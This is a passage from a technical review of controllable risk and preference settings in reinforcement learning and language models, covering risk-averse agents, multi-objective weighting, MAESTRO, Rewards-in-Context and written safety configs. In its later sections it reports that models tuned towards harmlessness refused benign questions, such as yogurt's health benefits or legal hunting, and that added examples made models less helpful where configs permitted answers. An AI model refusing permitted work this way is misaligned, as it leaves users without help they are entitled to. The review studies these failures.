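The researchers worked out the best strategy for a light south wind, which turns the agent 25% of the time. They represented each action's possible returns with 50 values, so a risk level of 0.1 uses only five of them. They then changed the wind without updating the estimates and ran the agent 100 times at each risk level, from cautious to neutral in steps of 0.1.

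| Wind | Failures at the best level | Average over levels | Failures at the worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light south (familiar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 34% | 44% | 49% |

The best level was 0.5 in the strong south wind, 0.1 in one of the other two winds, and 0.9 in the other. The paper's table and text disagree about which of those two winds was which. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the right level depends on the conditions in ways users can't easily predict, and that the choice matters more as conditions become less familiar.

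The data support this less well than it seems. With 100 runs and a true failure rate of 27%, the measured rate is typically off by about 4 percentage points. If ten levels were all equally good, luck alone would still separate the best from the worst by about 14 points on average. The observed difference in the north wind was 11 points. In the east wind, luck would produce a difference of about 15 points, and the observed difference was 15. Chance differences are also larger when the failure rate is closer to 50%, so luck would widen the gap in the harder winds. The best levels follow no pattern, as one would expect if the level hardly mattered.

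The table shows that the agent never failed in the familiar south wind, but in an east wind it failed at least a third of the time at every level of risk aversion. Even the most cautious setting only made the agent focus on the worst outcomes of a south wind, because the dial changes how much weight the agent gives to bad outcomes it already knows about and can't add new ones.

### Levels that the system sets for itself

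Schubert and colleagues also trained two simulated robots, an ant and a one-legged hopper, while randomly varying body mass and foot friction by up to 20%. They compared fixed risk-aversion levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, training separately for each. For the ant, 0.25 worked best and 0.75 was a poor choice, but the order was reversed for the hopper. So a level of risk aversion carries over between tasks no better than a cost limit does, even though it is a percentage and so looks comparable.

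In the proposed solution, the program sets the level instead of the user, adjusting it at every step based on how unfamiliar the situation is. It measures unfamiliarity with two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first network's output in the situations the robot encounters. The prediction error $u$ is small in common situations and larger in rare ones, and the level is $\alpha = e^{-u}$. An error of 0 gives a level of 1 (no special caution), an error of 1 gives 0.37, and an error of 2.3 gives 0.1.

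On the ant, this automatic level earned at least 14% more reward than any fixed level or no risk aversion. On the hopper, it did about as well as the best fixed level. Across their experiments, Schubert and colleagues report up to seven times fewer failures with the automatic level than with fixed levels.

Like the alarm that Gautam and colleagues built from prediction errors, the measure responds to unfamiliar situations but not to unfamiliar requests. It also lowers the level most where the robot has the least experience, which is where the estimates of the worst outcomes are least reliable. In an entirely new wind, the grid agent would probably become very cautious about the wrong things.

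## Simulated tasks in which the user weights several goals

Preference weights are numbers that add up to one and set how much each of several goals counts. The owner of the delivery robot might put 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety. The system multiplies its return on each goal by that goal's weight and tries to maximize the sum. Some language models take the same kind of weights for goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

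A weight is a less precise request than a cost limit. An owner can check a limit of two near-collisions against the robot's log, but a safety weight of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any particular number of near-collisions. An owner who sets it is only asking for the best trade-off available at that weighting.

One way of driving dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of ways of driving that no other way dominates. A robot on the front can gain speed only by giving up some safety. The user's weights are supposed to determine where on the front the robot operates.

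### Trade-offs that no weight selects

Suppose the robot can drive in three ways. Fast driving earns 10 points for speed and none for safety, careful driving earns none for speed and 10 for safety, and balanced driving earns 4 for each. None of the three dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front. The table shows their weighted sums.

| Weight on speed | Fast | Balanced | Careful | Robot's choice |
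|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Careful |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Careful |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | Fast |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | Fast |

Moving the weight from 0.2 to 0.4, or from 0.6 to 0.8, changes nothing, but moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 takes safety from 10 points to zero. The robot never chooses balanced driving, because one of the other two driving styles always has a weighted score of at least 5. If balanced driving earned 6 points for each goal, the robot would choose it at weights between 0.4 and 0.6. The owner sees only the weights, so they cannot tell which changes in weight will alter the robot's driving.

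*gTLO* (2022) uses the term "convex coverage set" for the trade-offs that some weighted sum can select. The rest lie in concave parts of the front. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested the weighted sum on Deep-Sea Treasure, a small game in which the player must balance the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. With 11 weightings, the weighted sum failed to find the solutions in the concave parts of the front. A method that keeps every undominated solution during learning missed only one.

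Developers can replace the sum with a different rule. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes Chebyshev scalarisation, which measures how far each option falls short of an ideal point on each goal and multiplies each shortfall by the goal's weight. It then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of 10 points on both goals and equal weights, fast and careful driving each score 5 and balanced driving scores 3, so the rule picks balanced driving. Such rules are harder to train with, because standard learning algorithms assume that rewards add up over the steps of a run. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take weights as input, also found that a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule still had difficulty with fronts that have both dents and breaks.

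*Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) cites a proof that the set of achievable average returns has no dents if the policy may act at random. A robot that drives fast on half its trips and carefully on the other half averages 5 points on each goal, which beats balanced driving. The weighted sum can therefore still be used to find the front, but it doesn't give the owner a smoother dial. At a weight of 0.5, every mixture of fast and careful driving scores 5, so the weight can't select the even mixture. At any other weight, the robot goes back to one extreme. Under the even mixture, the robot also drives recklessly on half its trips, which is probably not what the owner meant by a compromise.

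### A test at familiar weights

These jumps would remain even if training were perfect, but training adds other problems. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) measured these problems in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They define controllability as how reliably a change in the weights produces the intended change in behaviour. They used three games with three goals each: Tetris, a version of Snake with 256 snakes, and a battle game between two teams of five.

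They trained 30 agents per method and game, then selected the best runs by success at the game and by return at equal weights. One method takes the weights as an input. Two others ignore them: the same algorithm without that input, and ordinary PPO trained on a single total reward. The researchers ran the conditioned agent at 30 evenly spaced weight settings. For each goal they ranked the 30 weights, ranked the 30 returns on that goal, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of ranks (Spearman's rank correlation):

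$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(R_w, R_v)}{\sigma_{R_w}\,\sigma_{R_v}}$$

Here $R_w$ and $R_v$ are the ranks of the weights and the returns, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brought a higher return, −1 means that it always brought a lower return, and a value near 0 means no consistent relation.

| Game | Goal | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
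| Tetris | Clear several lines at once | 0.874 |
| Tetris | Drop pieces quickly | 0.733 |
| Tetris | Rotate pieces | 0.695 |
| Snake | Eat food | −0.160 |
| Snake | Eat the corpses of other snakes | −0.655 |
| Snake | Avoid dying | 0.959 |
| Battle game | Avoid dying | 0.520 |
| Battle game | Gain experience | 0.737 |
| Battle game | Destroy towers | 0.056 |

All three goals in Tetris responded in the right direction. When the researchers switched the weights in the middle of a game to rotation only, the agent visibly rotated pieces more often after a short delay. In Snake, putting more weight on corpses generally led to a lower return from corpses. In the battle game, the weight on towers had no clear effect. (With 30 settings, a measured value of 0.056 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4.)

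Training repeatedly drew new weights from the whole range, so the agents had trained across all of these settings. The reversed goal and the unresponsive goal were therefore failures at familiar settings, and a warning about unfamiliar ones would not have covered them.

Even a perfect agent might have a rank correlation below 1, because at any given weight on rotation, the other two weights can split the remainder in many ways, and the split affects how much the agent rotates. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of the change, so returns of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 count the same as returns of 1, 50 and 100. Like any correlation, it can be high even if the return falls over part of the range as the weight rises.

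The negative value for corpses is harder to excuse. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest reward design, the training process or the structure of the game as possible causes. The reward sizes do look odd. A corpse is worth 0.01 points and a death subtracts 1 point, so with a weight of 0.9 on corpses and 0.1 on survival, one death still outweighs eleven corpses. A user who reads 0.9 as "almost only corpses" would be badly wrong. But reward size can't be the whole explanation. In the battle game, a unit of experience is worth 0.0017 points and a tower 4.53, yet experience responded far better to its weight. In Snake, the other snakes' behavior may also matter, because if they all follow the same policy at the same weights, changing the weights also changes how many of them die and leave corpses.

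### Why an agent that ignores its weights can score well

Most studies of weighted goals report hypervolume instead of a correlation. With two goals, hypervolume is the area between a fixed reference point and the best trade-offs the agent achieved. Another common score, expected utility, takes the agent's best trade-off for each weighting and averages the resulting weighted sums.

Suppose an agent ignores the weights and always earns 6 points on both goals. Measured from zero, its hypervolume is 36 and its expected utility is 6. A second agent responds correctly to the weights and earns (7, 2), (5, 5) or (2, 7), depending on what they are. Its hypervolume is 33 and its expected utility is 5.8, so it scores lower on both. Neither score depends on which setting produced which result. If someone reversed the second agent's dial, so that asking for speed produced safety, both scores would stay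 the same.

Ordinary PPO scored higher than the agent that follows weights in two of the three games. Its hypervolume was 1.33 against 0.37 in the battle game and 1.17 against 1.02 in Snake, and its expected utility was also higher in both. The agent that follows weights won only in Tetris, with a hypervolume of 0.43 against 0.13. PPO may have been the better player in the games it won, and someone who never touches the dial might reasonably prefer it, but the ranking is misleading for anyone who wants to use the dial.

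Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for unresponsive weights. They find that a single policy often settles on a safe average behaviour and ignores changes in the weights. In their tests on simulated robots, the learning signals of different goals pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. If one goal pushes an action up by 5 and another pushes it down by 4, equal weights leave a net push of only 0.5. Their method processes each goal's signal separately and applies the weights afterwards. It also adds a penalty:

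$$\left(D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,\omega)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s,\omega')\big) - \alpha\,\lVert\omega-\omega'\rVert_1\right)^2$$

The first term measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between two nearby weight settings, $\omega$ and $\omega'$. The second is a constant $\alpha$ times the distance between those settings. The penalty is zero only if behaviour changes in proportion to the weights.

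The penalty trains sensitivity directly, but a change in the wrong direction satisfies it equally well, so the correct direction has to come from the rest of the training. Ambadkar and colleagues report better hypervolume and expected utility than earlier methods, but neither metric shows whether the change is in the right direction.

### Withholding weights from the recordings

Testing what happens at unfamiliar weights requires data with known gaps. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) provides the starting point, a collection of 1.8 million recorded runs of simulated robots, with each run labelled with the weights in force. For most of the robots, the trade-off is between speed and energy use. For the hopper it is between running and jumping, and for the ant it is between distance in one direction and distance in another.

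Zhu and colleagues adapted the Decision Transformer and RvS to take weights as well as a requested return for each goal. The transformer tended to ignore the weights when they were a separate input, and attaching them to each of the other inputs worked better. No recorded run achieved the maximum return on every goal at once, and no policy could, so their program learns which returns are realistic to request for each weighting. On the half-cheetah, the adapted models came within half a percent of the hypervolume of the policies that had produced the recordings.

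Those results came from data with good coverage. In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) removed 30% of the runs in two ways. They sorted the runs by the weight on the first goal, then cut either three gaps of 10% each from the middle or 15% from each end. The first method tests settings between trained values, and the second tests settings beyond them.

MODULI plans with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps, leaving a sequence of future situations. A separate network then works out which action leads to the next situation in the plan. To avoid impossible requests, MODULI scales each run's returns against those of runs with nearly the same weights and targets the best returns among them. On the walker, even with complete data, scaling against the whole dataset instead cut the hypervolume from 5.20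 million to 2.70 million.

At missing weights, the basic model tended to produce the plan for the nearest weights in the data, which is saturation. Yuan and colleagues therefore added what they call sliding guidance:

1. **Learn the trend.** A second network learns how the diffusion model's output $\epsilon$ changes per unit of weight, by comparing outputs at slightly higher and slightly lower weights:

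$$\frac{\epsilon(\omega+\Delta\omega)-\epsilon(\omega-\Delta\omega)}{2\,\Delta\omega}$$

2. **Start from known ground.** For a missing weight, the program finds the nearest weight in the data.
3. **Slide.** Over the ten steps of noise removal, it moves the weight gradually from the known value to the requested one and adds the learned change each time.

Yuan and colleagues give the example of a swimming robot whose strokes grow larger as the weight shifts from saving energy to speed. Sliding guidance continues that pattern past the last weight in the data. If the data end at a speed weight of 0.8 and the user asks for 0.95, each step moves the plan by 0.015.

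The table shows return deviation, which measures the gap between the returns achieved at the missing weights and the best returns expected there. The figures are in thousands, and lower is better. All the models were trained on runs by expert policies.

| Task and missing weights | Imitation | Decision Transformer | RvS | MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, gaps | 1.72 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
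| Walker, both ends | 1.88 | 1.07 | 1.45 | 0.28 |
| Half-cheetah, gaps | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Half-cheetah, both ends | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper, gaps | 3.92 | 1.42 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Hopper, both ends | 3.83 | 4.24 | 1.37 | 2.42 |

Plots of individual results show that imitation earned very low returns at missing weights and didn't match the requested trade-off. RvS did better, but most of its results still missed the requested trade-off. In the walker's gaps, MODULI's deviation was 77% lower than that of RvS. Its hypervolume was only 1% higher, at 5.20 million compared with 5.14 million, so comparing hypervolume alone would have shown almost no difference.

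MODULI had the lowest deviation in all twelve tests with gaps (six robot tasks, each with expert and lower-quality recordings) and in eight of the twelve with the ends removed. Its deviation was always larger at the ends than in the gaps, and eleven times as large on the hopper with expert data. Yuan and colleagues say that the model extends the front only slightly. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) reports that another model had trouble at extreme weights in a resource-gathering game, where overly aggressive behaviour ended runs early.

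Extrapolating a trend fails if the trend changes outside the data. In the example with three ways of driving, behaviour doesn't change between speed weights of 0.2 and 0.4, so a model trained only on those weights would predict no change at 0.6, where the robot should switch to fast driving. The later steps of the slide also query both networks at weights outside the data, so the method still depends on the outputs it is meant to improve.

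FP2, a model from November 2026, improved on some of these results. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained it first on all the remaining runs and then on the best of them. Its hypervolume was higher than MODULI's in 11 of 12 tests with expert data. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how well each result's trade-off matched the one expected for its weights. Most scores for both models were above 0.9, except on the hopper with gaps, where MODULI scored 0.43 and FP2 0.56.

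Before the second stage of training, FP2 scored 0.92 on that task. Training on the best runs raised the hypervolume from 20.1 million to 20.8 million, but the results matched the weights much less closely. In a separate test at only the withheld weights, the hopper scored 0.54. A short round of training on the missing runs raised this only to 0.60, so missing data can't be the hopper's only problem.

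### Relabelling past experience

A system that learns by acting can lose coverage of some goal weights even if no one deletes data. Such systems store each step with the goal weights in use at the time and train on random samples of these steps. The agent normally learns only about a speed weight of 0.9 from a run collected at that weight. Relabelling changes the stored weight so that the agent can also learn about other weights from the same step.

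Relabelling comes from tasks with a target location. If a robot tries to reach one spot and ends up at another, the run is still a valid example of how to reach the second spot. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to weights and found that hypervolume rose in five of six tasks and expected utility in four. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested relabelling with four algorithms on nine tasks. It worsened results in 19 of the 36 combinations, improved them in one, and had no clear effect in the other 16.

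Both studies include the base algorithm CAPQL and share six tasks, so their results are easy to compare. Bonin and colleagues express the change in standard deviations of expected utility.

| Task | Shianifar and colleagues: expected utility before and after | Bonin and colleagues: change |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, two goals | 2,371 → 2,943 | −3.48 |
| Walker | 1,056 → 1,321 | −2.16 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,617 → 1,603 | −0.63 |
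| Humanoid | 323 → 1,613 | +0.12 |
| Ant, two goals | 1,823 → 2,061 | +0.04 |
| Swimmer | 22.2 → 22.1 | −0.48 |

Shianifar and colleagues keep every original step and add relabelled copies, which make up 30% to 70% of each training batch. Many of the copies carry weights close to the original ones, and the researchers could filter out copies whose new weights fitted the run poorly. Bonin and colleagues relabel each step with the trade-off the agent achieved. In one passage they describe the relabelled steps as additions to the originals, but in their later tests they treat full relabelling as a replacement of the requested weights.

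Relabelling causes trouble because the trade-off an agent achieves may be an accident. Bonin and colleagues describe a hopper that should balance speed against energy but falls over after a brief shuffle forward. Relabelling treats the shuffle's trade-off as the one the user wanted. After many such falls, the agent has practised mostly on a narrow band of weights. On average across the harmed cases, the policy's result was more than 10% below the ordinary agent's on 69% of all possible weights. Bonin and colleagues call this preference coverage collapse.

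Other tests support this explanation. On the two-goal hopper, relabelling up to half of the steps did no harm, relabelling three quarters did some, and relabelling all of them did severe harm. Blending the requested and achieved values in each label also worked. For example, if the request was 0.8 for speed and the run achieved 0.2, a label made of three parts request and one part achievement is 0.65. This blend repaired 16 of the 19 harmed cases and cut the share of weights that were neglected from 69% to 6%.

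So the studies contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. The mix that Shianifar and colleagues used falls mostly within the range that Bonin and colleagues found harmless or mildly harmful. That explains why it did no serious harm, but not the fivefold gain on the humanoid. The nearby weights or the longer training (300,000 steps against 150,000) may have helped. The size of the gains is also less certain because the positive study had only five training runs per method, while most comparisons in the negative one had 16 or more.

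Bonin and colleagues also found a flaw that matters for safety: the usual relabelling formula sets negative returns to zero before turning them into weights. A goal scored only by penalties, such as saving energy, therefore gets no weight, however well the agent did on it. On four tasks, this made 86% to 100% of the new labels useless. A delivery robot that earned 30 points for speed and lost 5 for near-collisions would get a label of 1 for speed and 0 for safety. If those labels replaced the originals, the robot would practise only for owners who don't care about near-collisions, even though its developers had asked for every weighting during training.

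## Language models given a numerical trade-off or a written safety policy

A language model's dial is often text in its prompt, the input that the model reads before it answers. The user can write a number there, such as a target score for harmlessness, or a paragraph about what the model may and may not discuss. Unlike the simulated robots, the model has already processed billions of other texts that contain words like "harmless", so it may respond reasonably to a setting that never came up when its developers trained the dial.

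### Target scores in the prompt

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, applied the Decision Transformer's method to Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They started with 160,000 prompts and their responses. Separate networks called reward models scored each response for qualities such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. A program rounded the scores to one decimal place and added them to the prompt, and the model learnt to produce the response that had received those scores.

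The data had the usual coverage problem, with mostly middling scores and few responses close to the best available combinations of harmlessness and helpfulness. Yang and colleagues therefore had the trained model generate 20,000 more responses, each time requesting the highest score on every goal except one and a random score on that one. They discarded responses that fell below the 70th percentile on every goal, then trained the model on the rest together with the best of the original data. This improved the trade-offs the model could reach, although training on the original data alone had already produced a fair range. In a test with a single goal, the achieved scores rose with the requested ones.

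Most users think in weights instead of scores, so the method translates one into the other. With $N$ goals and a weight $w_i$ on goal $i$, the requested score is

$$f_i(w_i) = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/N \\ r_i^{\min} + N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) & \text{if } w_i < 1/N \end{cases}$$

where $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the training data. Weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness become a request for the highest harmlessness score and a helpfulness score 40% of the way up the range. Equal weights become a request for the highest score on both, which is the combination the original data lacked.

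On the cautious half of the dial, as the weight on harmlessness rises from 0.5 to 1, the formula keeps the requested harmlessness score at its maximum while lowering the requested helpfulness score from the highest in the data to the lowest. A user who raises the weight in this range is therefore asking for less helpful answers that are no more harmless. Making each requested score proportional to its weight avoids this, but gave worse trade-offs in the tests.

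### Percentages in the prompt

MAESTRO, a method from October 2026, puts the weights themselves in the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, start each prompt with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each goal. They also use Llama 2, but train it by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, reward models score it on each goal, and training increases the weighted sum of the scores.

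Someone can type a target score far above anything in the data, but a weight expressed as a percentage always lies between 0 and 100. An unfamiliar weight is therefore one that rarely came up in training, and the developer decides how often each weight appears. Lee and colleagues compared three fixed distributions for randomly drawing the weights, and the shares below follow from those distributions.

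| Weights drawn | One goal below 10% | Both goals between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly near the ends | 41% of prompts | 13% |
| Evenly | 20% | 20% |
| Mostly near the centre | 0.2% | 47% |

Drawing weights near the centre worked best of the three choices for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness. The model covered a wide range of trade-offs even though extreme weights came up only about once in 560 prompts. For humour against helpfulness, the same choice worked worst and the range of trade-offs collapsed, although extreme weights came up just as often. A developer who knows only how often each weight appeared in training can't tell at which weights the model will perform poorly, because that also depends on the goals.

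MAESTRO responds by changing the distribution during training. An "adversary", here a small program that draws the weights, keeps moving towards those with the lowest scores:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters, $J_w$ is its average weighted score at weights $w$, and $\alpha$ contains one number per goal. The numbers in $\alpha$ set the shape of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random weights that add up to one. Training starts with an even distribution and repeats three steps.

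1. **Probe.** The program draws weights for eight prompts and lets the model respond. It rates each response on each goal by comparing it with the others in the batch, then adds up the ratings using the weights.
2. **Shift.** If responses with a high weight on harmlessness did better than average, the program lowers the harmlessness number in $\alpha$, so such weights come up less often. If they did worse, it raises the number.
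3. **Train.** It draws weights for 64 more prompts from the new distribution and trains the model on its responses.

But a low score doesn't always mean the model needs more training. In the earlier example of a robot that can drive fast, carefully or in a balanced way, the best possible weighted score is 10 at either extreme and 5 at equal weights. An adversary would keep choosing equal weights even if the robot already drove as well as possible at that setting.

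MAESTRO's success on humour against helpfulness is also hard to explain. Lee and colleagues observe that the weighted scores are much higher at the extremes than near the centre, and conclude that the adversary concentrates on the compromises in between. Yet concentrating on the centre throughout training was the worst of the three fixed choices for this pair, and MAESTRO did better than all three. It may matter that MAESTRO's training starts with even coverage and shifts gradually.

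On BeaverTails, a collection of mostly risky questions, the lowest weighted score for harmlessness and helpfulness across eleven weightings was 0.76 for MAESTRO and 0.02 for Rewards-in-Context. MAESTRO needed about 9 hours of processor time, compared with 102 for training a separate model at each weighting. But each method looks best in its inventors' own tests. Yang and colleagues found that Rewards-in-Context beat a method that averages the parameters of specialised models, but it lost to that method in the newer comparison.

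Lee and colleagues found their largest advantage on BeaverTails, which has longer prompts than their other set of questions. They suggest that the rest of the prompt weakens the effect of a short sentence about weights on the response. The requested return similarly had too little effect on the Decision Transformer. A user with a long document in the prompt might therefore find the dial less effective than in a short test, unless training has made the model responsive to the weights.

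Other researchers have put the weights elsewhere or chosen them differently. Lee and colleagues describe Panacea, which builds the weights into the network's layers, and Conditional Language Policy, which blends copies of the parameters according to the weights. Preference Orchestrator predicts suitable weights from each prompt, so the user doesn't set them. MO-ODPO writes the weights into the prompt and trains the model to prefer whichever of two responses has the higher weighted score. Its developers had to tune the distribution of weights for each task, and the effect of the tuning reversed between two benchmarks. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt MO-ODPO on Llama 2, its responses hardly varied with the weights. They attribute this to their setup, since the original study used a larger model and found a wide range.

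### New goals and new scorers

Lee and colleagues also tested MAESTRO on pairs of goals it hadn't trained on. They took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the sentence and descriptions in the prompt, and asked it to trade humour against helpfulness. They did the reverse with a model trained on humour. The trained models covered a range four to five times as wide as that of the same language model without this training, which barely responded to the percentages. They conclude that MAESTRO learns to follow a stated preference, whatever the goals.

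This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Helpfulness was in both pairs, so only one goal was new each time. The humour scorer also gives higher scores to short, casual replies than to long explanations, so a model that had only learnt to write less when the weight on helpfulness fell would probably score somewhat higher on humour without making any jokes. A pair with two new goals would test the conclusion better.

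In another test, the researchers rescored the same responses with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the results of Rewards-in-Context collapsed on both sets of questions, a problem that scoring with the original reward models would have missed. Its dial is set to a number on a particular reward model's scale, and training had apparently taught it to score well on that reward model instead of being harmless or helpful in general.

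The new scorers exposed another problem, which affected every method. With a high weight on harmlessness, the models refused to answer questions such as what health benefits yogurt has. The original harmlessness scorer gives such refusals high scores, but the new one gives them low scores. On that set of questions, turning the dial far towards harmlessness therefore lowered both helpfulness and harmlessness as measured by the new scorers.

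An example from Lee and colleagues suggests that BeaverTails has this problem too, although they consider it exempt because its prompts are genuinely harmful and refusal is correct. They asked a model trained on BeaverTails which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, rabbits and other game. At equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it said it couldn't answer. Hunting these animals is legal in many places, and the middle setting gave the most responsible answer. A user who chose 100% harmlessness for safety would have lost the advice about laws and licences as well as the list.

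Sometimes a dial has no effect because the goals it balances don't conflict enough. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness put a pair of responses in the same order only 26% of the time, so those goals conflict strongly. For one pair of goals in a summarisation task, the figure was 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With those goals, MAESTRO gave almost the same summaries at every weighting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. A developer should check how much two goals conflict before attributing low sensitivity to the model.

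### Safety policies in words

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) uses a "safety config", a description in ordinary language of what the model may and may not produce. A config can include rules that a percentage can't express, such as a game studio's rule that battle scenes may show blood but no severed limbs. It goes into the system prompt, the part of the input that the operator controls. Only authorised people, such as a company's safety experts, may propose a config. The model's provider reviews it, changes it if necessary, and then gives the company access to the model with that config fixed in place. Ordinary users can't edit it. Yang and colleagues had warned that someone could ask a model with a numerical dial for a harmful score, a risk these restrictions are meant to prevent.

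To measure whether a model follows its config, Zhang and colleagues multiply two judgements of each response. In the form of an average over $n$ prompts, the score is

$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j f_j$$

where $h_j$ is helpfulness from 0 to 1, and $f_j$ is 1 if the response complies with the config and −1 if it doesn't. A fully helpful, permitted answer counts as 1, a refusal as 0, and a fully helpful, forbidden answer as −1. Suppose a config permits half of the test requests. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that ignores the config and answers everything. A model that answers the permitted half and refuses the rest scores 0.5. It can score higher only by offering something useful and permitted in place of the forbidden content, so 0.5 on such a test can mean perfect obedience.

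Their human-written benchmark, CoSApien, has five configs with 40 prompts each. Besides the game studio, the configs include a public prosecutor's office and a publisher of children's books in Arab and Islamic regions. Some prompts ask for permitted content, some for forbidden content, and 21 of the 200 ask for both. For example, a prompt might request a battle scene and racist jokes, and a good response would write the battle and leave out the jokes.

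Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to follow written safety policies, or configs. They divided risky content into eight categories. A config can permit any subset of these, which makes 256 combinations, and ten sentence templates turned the combinations into 2,560 written policies. A program penalised each category of permitted risk in a response by 0.1, failure to answer by 1 and each category of forbidden risk by 3. The model was then trained to favour responses with lower penalties, so that it would prefer a useful answer containing permitted violence to a refusal, but would refuse rather than give an answer containing forbidden content.

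The training left out permissions for weapons, drugs and sexual content. A larger test of 3,200 prompts compared five configs like those used in training with three that permitted these categories.

| Model and method | Score, seen configs | Score, unseen configs | Helpful but forbidden, seen | Helpful but forbidden, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, config in prompt | 0.182 | 0.091 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
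| Llama 3.1, config and five examples | 0.217 | 0.141 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on configs | 0.408 | 0.293 | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o, config in prompt | 0.264 | 0.212 | 0.8% | 1.8% |

The table gives little sign that unfamiliarity itself lowered the trained model's score. That model scored 28% lower on unseen configs than on seen ones, but ordinary Llama 3.1 with a config in its prompt scored 50% lower, and GPT-4o scored 20% lower. Neither had gone through this training, so the seen configs were no more familiar to them than the unseen ones. The prompts about weapons, drugs and sex were probably harder, or the models were more likely to refuse them. The unseen configs were also only mildly unfamiliar, since they put a new category into the same kind of sentence.

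The training made the model much more useful to companies that need unusual permissions, but it also raised the share of helpful, forbidden answers from 2.0% to 5.2%. The original model had avoided most violations by refusing often. Refusals may also explain why the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 0.281 without special prompting to 0.251 with a method that puts the config in the prompt, and to 0.222 when the researchers added five worked examples. With the larger GPT-4o, examples reduced the share of helpful, permitted answers from 32.8% to 28.9% on seen configs, though violations were already below 1%. The examples seem to have made these models less willing to help, even where the config gave permission.

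The five human-written configs are a better test of unfamiliar wording because Zhang and colleagues developed them separately from the training templates. A human annotator gave the trained model a score of 0.597, and 8% of its responses were helpful but forbidden. A comparison model with five examples in its prompt scored 0.363, and 23.5% of its responses were helpful but forbidden. Each config has only 40 prompts, though, and a model with no violations in 40 responses could still have a true violation rate of 7%.

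### Newer models and custom policies

Models have become better at following written policies since 2024. Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, ran newer models on CoSApien without the 21 mixed prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, scored 0.974 on permitted requests that involved some risk but none of the critical risks in the researchers' own list, and 0.000 on forbidden requests. A refusal counts as zero, so the model most likely answered nearly everything in the first group and refused nearly everything in the second. Its average was still slightly below that of a smaller model that offered alternatives to forbidden content, so ranking models by average would hide how well gpt-oss-120b distinguished the two groups.

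Si and colleagues also built their own model, PACT, from an 8-billion-parameter language model. PACT classifies a request by type of risk and looks up the policy's instruction for that type before responding. A fixed list of critical risks, such as terrorism, overrides anything the operator writes. For everything else, the operator can define a new type of risk and tell the model to comply, redirect the user to something constructive, or refuse.

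The test used 5,361 requests involving five types of risk absent from PACT's training. For each request, the policy was randomly set to require the model either to comply or to redirect.

| Model | Policy says comply | Policy says redirect |
|---|---|---|
| PACT | 0.885 | 0.228 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.541 | 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.486 | 0.309 |

PACT was far better at using an unfamiliar permission, but scored lower than the other two when the policy called for caution. Without its explicit classification step, PACT's average on this test fell by 58%, compared with 6% on CoSApien. Finding the relevant line of the policy before responding may be especially useful when that line is new. However, the policies still had a familiar format, and the same in-house model wrote both the test and most of PACT's training prompts.

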